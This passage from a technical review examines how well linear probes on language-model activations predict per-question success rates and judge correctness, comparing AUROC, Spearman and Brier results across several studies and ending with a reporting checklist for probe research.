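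On the AMC problems, GPT-OSS-20B has both kinds of result for the same questions.

| Reasoning | AUROC for the vote | Converted to Spearman | Spearman for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

On a common scale, the probes predicted the success rate better than they predicted the vote at every setting. This removes the evidence for the paper's claim, but it does not prove that one target is inherently easier to predict, because the two targets are different.

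The AUROC also fell as reasoning increased, but label noise is a weaker explanation here. Under the third assumption above, if a vote is right whenever at least three of the five answers are, a perfect probe would get an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 at all three settings, so something else must have lowered the observed values. As before, the words-only predictor's score fell too, from 0.69 to 0.63. The part of the AUROC above 0.5 shrank by 35% for both predictors. Perhaps the questions that GPT-OSS-20B still gets wrong after long reasoning look much like the ones it gets right.

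The paper's best-known figure, a fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, is an average over three other datasets of very different sizes. On MATH, with 5,000 test questions, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.848 to 0.855. On GSM8K it fell from 0.767 to 0.680. On the 2025 AIME problems it fell from 0.731 to 0.375, but the model failed only two of the 30 problems at high reasoning. With two failures, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of about 0.21, so 0.375 is well within the range expected by chance. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

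Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes to choose which of five models or settings should answer each question. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning for about 70% less money. Most of that saving doesn't require a probe, since using medium reasoning for every question costs 71% less than high reasoning and gets 91.4% right. In one run, using the probes got 92.1% right and cost about 7% more than medium reasoning, a useful gain but much smaller than the 70% saving suggests.

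### From trivia to mathematics

A probe that works on one dataset may have learned which topics the model is good at, without learning anything that applies to other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they separately averaged the activations for trivia questions it answered correctly and for those it got wrong, and used the direction between the two averages as the probe. Each label came from one answer at temperature zero, so it recorded whether that answer was right rather than the model's success rate on the question.

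| Test questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, as in training | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

The trivia probes predicted success on simple sums very well but failed on multi-step word problems, although the paper describes the split as one between factual knowledge and arithmetic. Probes trained on mathematics can do better on word problems, as the GPT-OSS-20B probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.76 on that dataset. Predicting success on word problems therefore seems to require different information from the activations than predicting success on trivia.

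On new trivia questions, a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model, beat the probe for five of the six models. On the three other kinds of factual question, the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons, with the exception of Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals. Testing only on the trivia dataset used for training would have suggested that the activations added nothing.

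Brier scores can make transfer look much worse than AUROC does, because they also penalise a change in the average success rate. Yang and colleagues trained a gpt-oss-20b probe on SimpleQA, where the model's average success rate is 4%, and tested it on GSM8K, where it is 96%. The Brier score was 0.85, about what a constant prediction of 4% would get. The probabilities were therefore useless on GSM8K, but the Brier score doesn't show whether the probe could still rank the questions.

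### Probes for model judges

The same problem affects probes that estimate whether a model judge has made the right decision. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied judges that reason about two answers and then choose between them. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the judge's output to predict whether the verdict was right, using the Brier score as the loss. Each label recorded whether a single verdict was right, so the target was response calibration.

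The experiments covered six dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. On held-out questions with objectively correct answers, from the same collection as the training data, the probes' ECE ranged from 0.018 to 0.075, while the ECE of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.074 to 0.213. The probes also had a lower ECE than stated confidence for all six models on JudgeBench, a difficult test that was not part of the probes' training.

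On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probes. Its ECE fell to between 0.007 and 0.078, while the probes' ECE rose to between 0.067 and 0.190. The judges usually state high confidence, which matched their accuracy on RewardBench because they were right more often there, while the probes became underconfident. The researchers argue that such caution may suit uses where wrong verdicts do serious harm. But if a system sends low-confidence verdicts to people for review, they would have to check many correct ones. Refitting the probe's confidence on a small graded sample from the new task might fix this.

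### When a linear probe is not enough

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) used probes to track a model's abilities during training without generating answers each time. For one version of OLMo3-7B, they compared linear probes with a small transformer that took the activations from every layer as input. The average AUROC on six benchmarks was 0.58 for the linear probes and 0.79 for the transformer.

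On mathematics, the linear probes in the training study had an AUROC of 0.47, which is below chance. Yang and colleagues got a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with a linear probe on a later, instruction-trained version of the model, and found that a small neural network did no better than their linear probes. The training study's linear probes may have been poorly fitted, or the earlier model's activations may be harder to read. The study's results therefore do not show that linear probes generally miss most of the information.

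Liu and colleagues estimated each question's success rate for these tests from eight answers. When they calculated the AUROC, they counted a question as a success if its estimated rate was 0.5 or more. A question with a true success rate of 0.45 would count as a success 52% of the time, which is the same problem as with the three-out-of-five cut-off in the previous section.

They also damaged the model by adding random noise to its parameters. Its average success rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.79 to 0.76. A developer who watched only the AUROC would have thought the probe was still working, although it had missed most of the drop in success rate.

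### Disagreement between models

A probe estimates uncertainty from a single model. Another method is to measure how much several separately trained models disagree. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared the two methods on next-token predictions. They compared each prediction with a stronger reference model's to estimate how much it could be improved. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted this room for improvement better than a linear probe on the hidden activations did.

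The target was uncertainty about one token, so the result may not apply to success rates on whole questions. Measuring disagreement also requires training and running several models, whereas a probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute. Still, a probe that outperforms stated confidence may not detect most of the uncertainty that other methods could.

### What a probe study should report

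Many of the doubts in this section would be easy to resolve if the papers had included a few more numbers. A study of a success-rate probe should report the following:

1. The number of answers sampled per question, separately for training and testing, along with the prompt and temperature. If the number differs between models, the study should also compare them at the same number.
2. The distribution of the labels, including their mean, variance and the shares at exactly 0 and 1. Releasing the number of correct answers for each question would let others calculate everything else.
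3. The noise ceiling for each score, next to the uncorrected result. For Spearman correlation with tied labels, this requires a simulation.
4. The scores of a constant prediction, a predictor that sees only the text, and the model's stated confidence after the same correction. A study of routing should also include the best single model at a similar cost.
5. Intervals from resampling whole questions, and the variation between several training runs of the probe. Small datasets need their own intervals before they enter an average.
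6. Results on at least one dataset from a different source, with separate measures of ranking and calibration. The average prediction and the average success rate should appear side by side, because a probe can keep its ranking while its probabilities become badly wrong.
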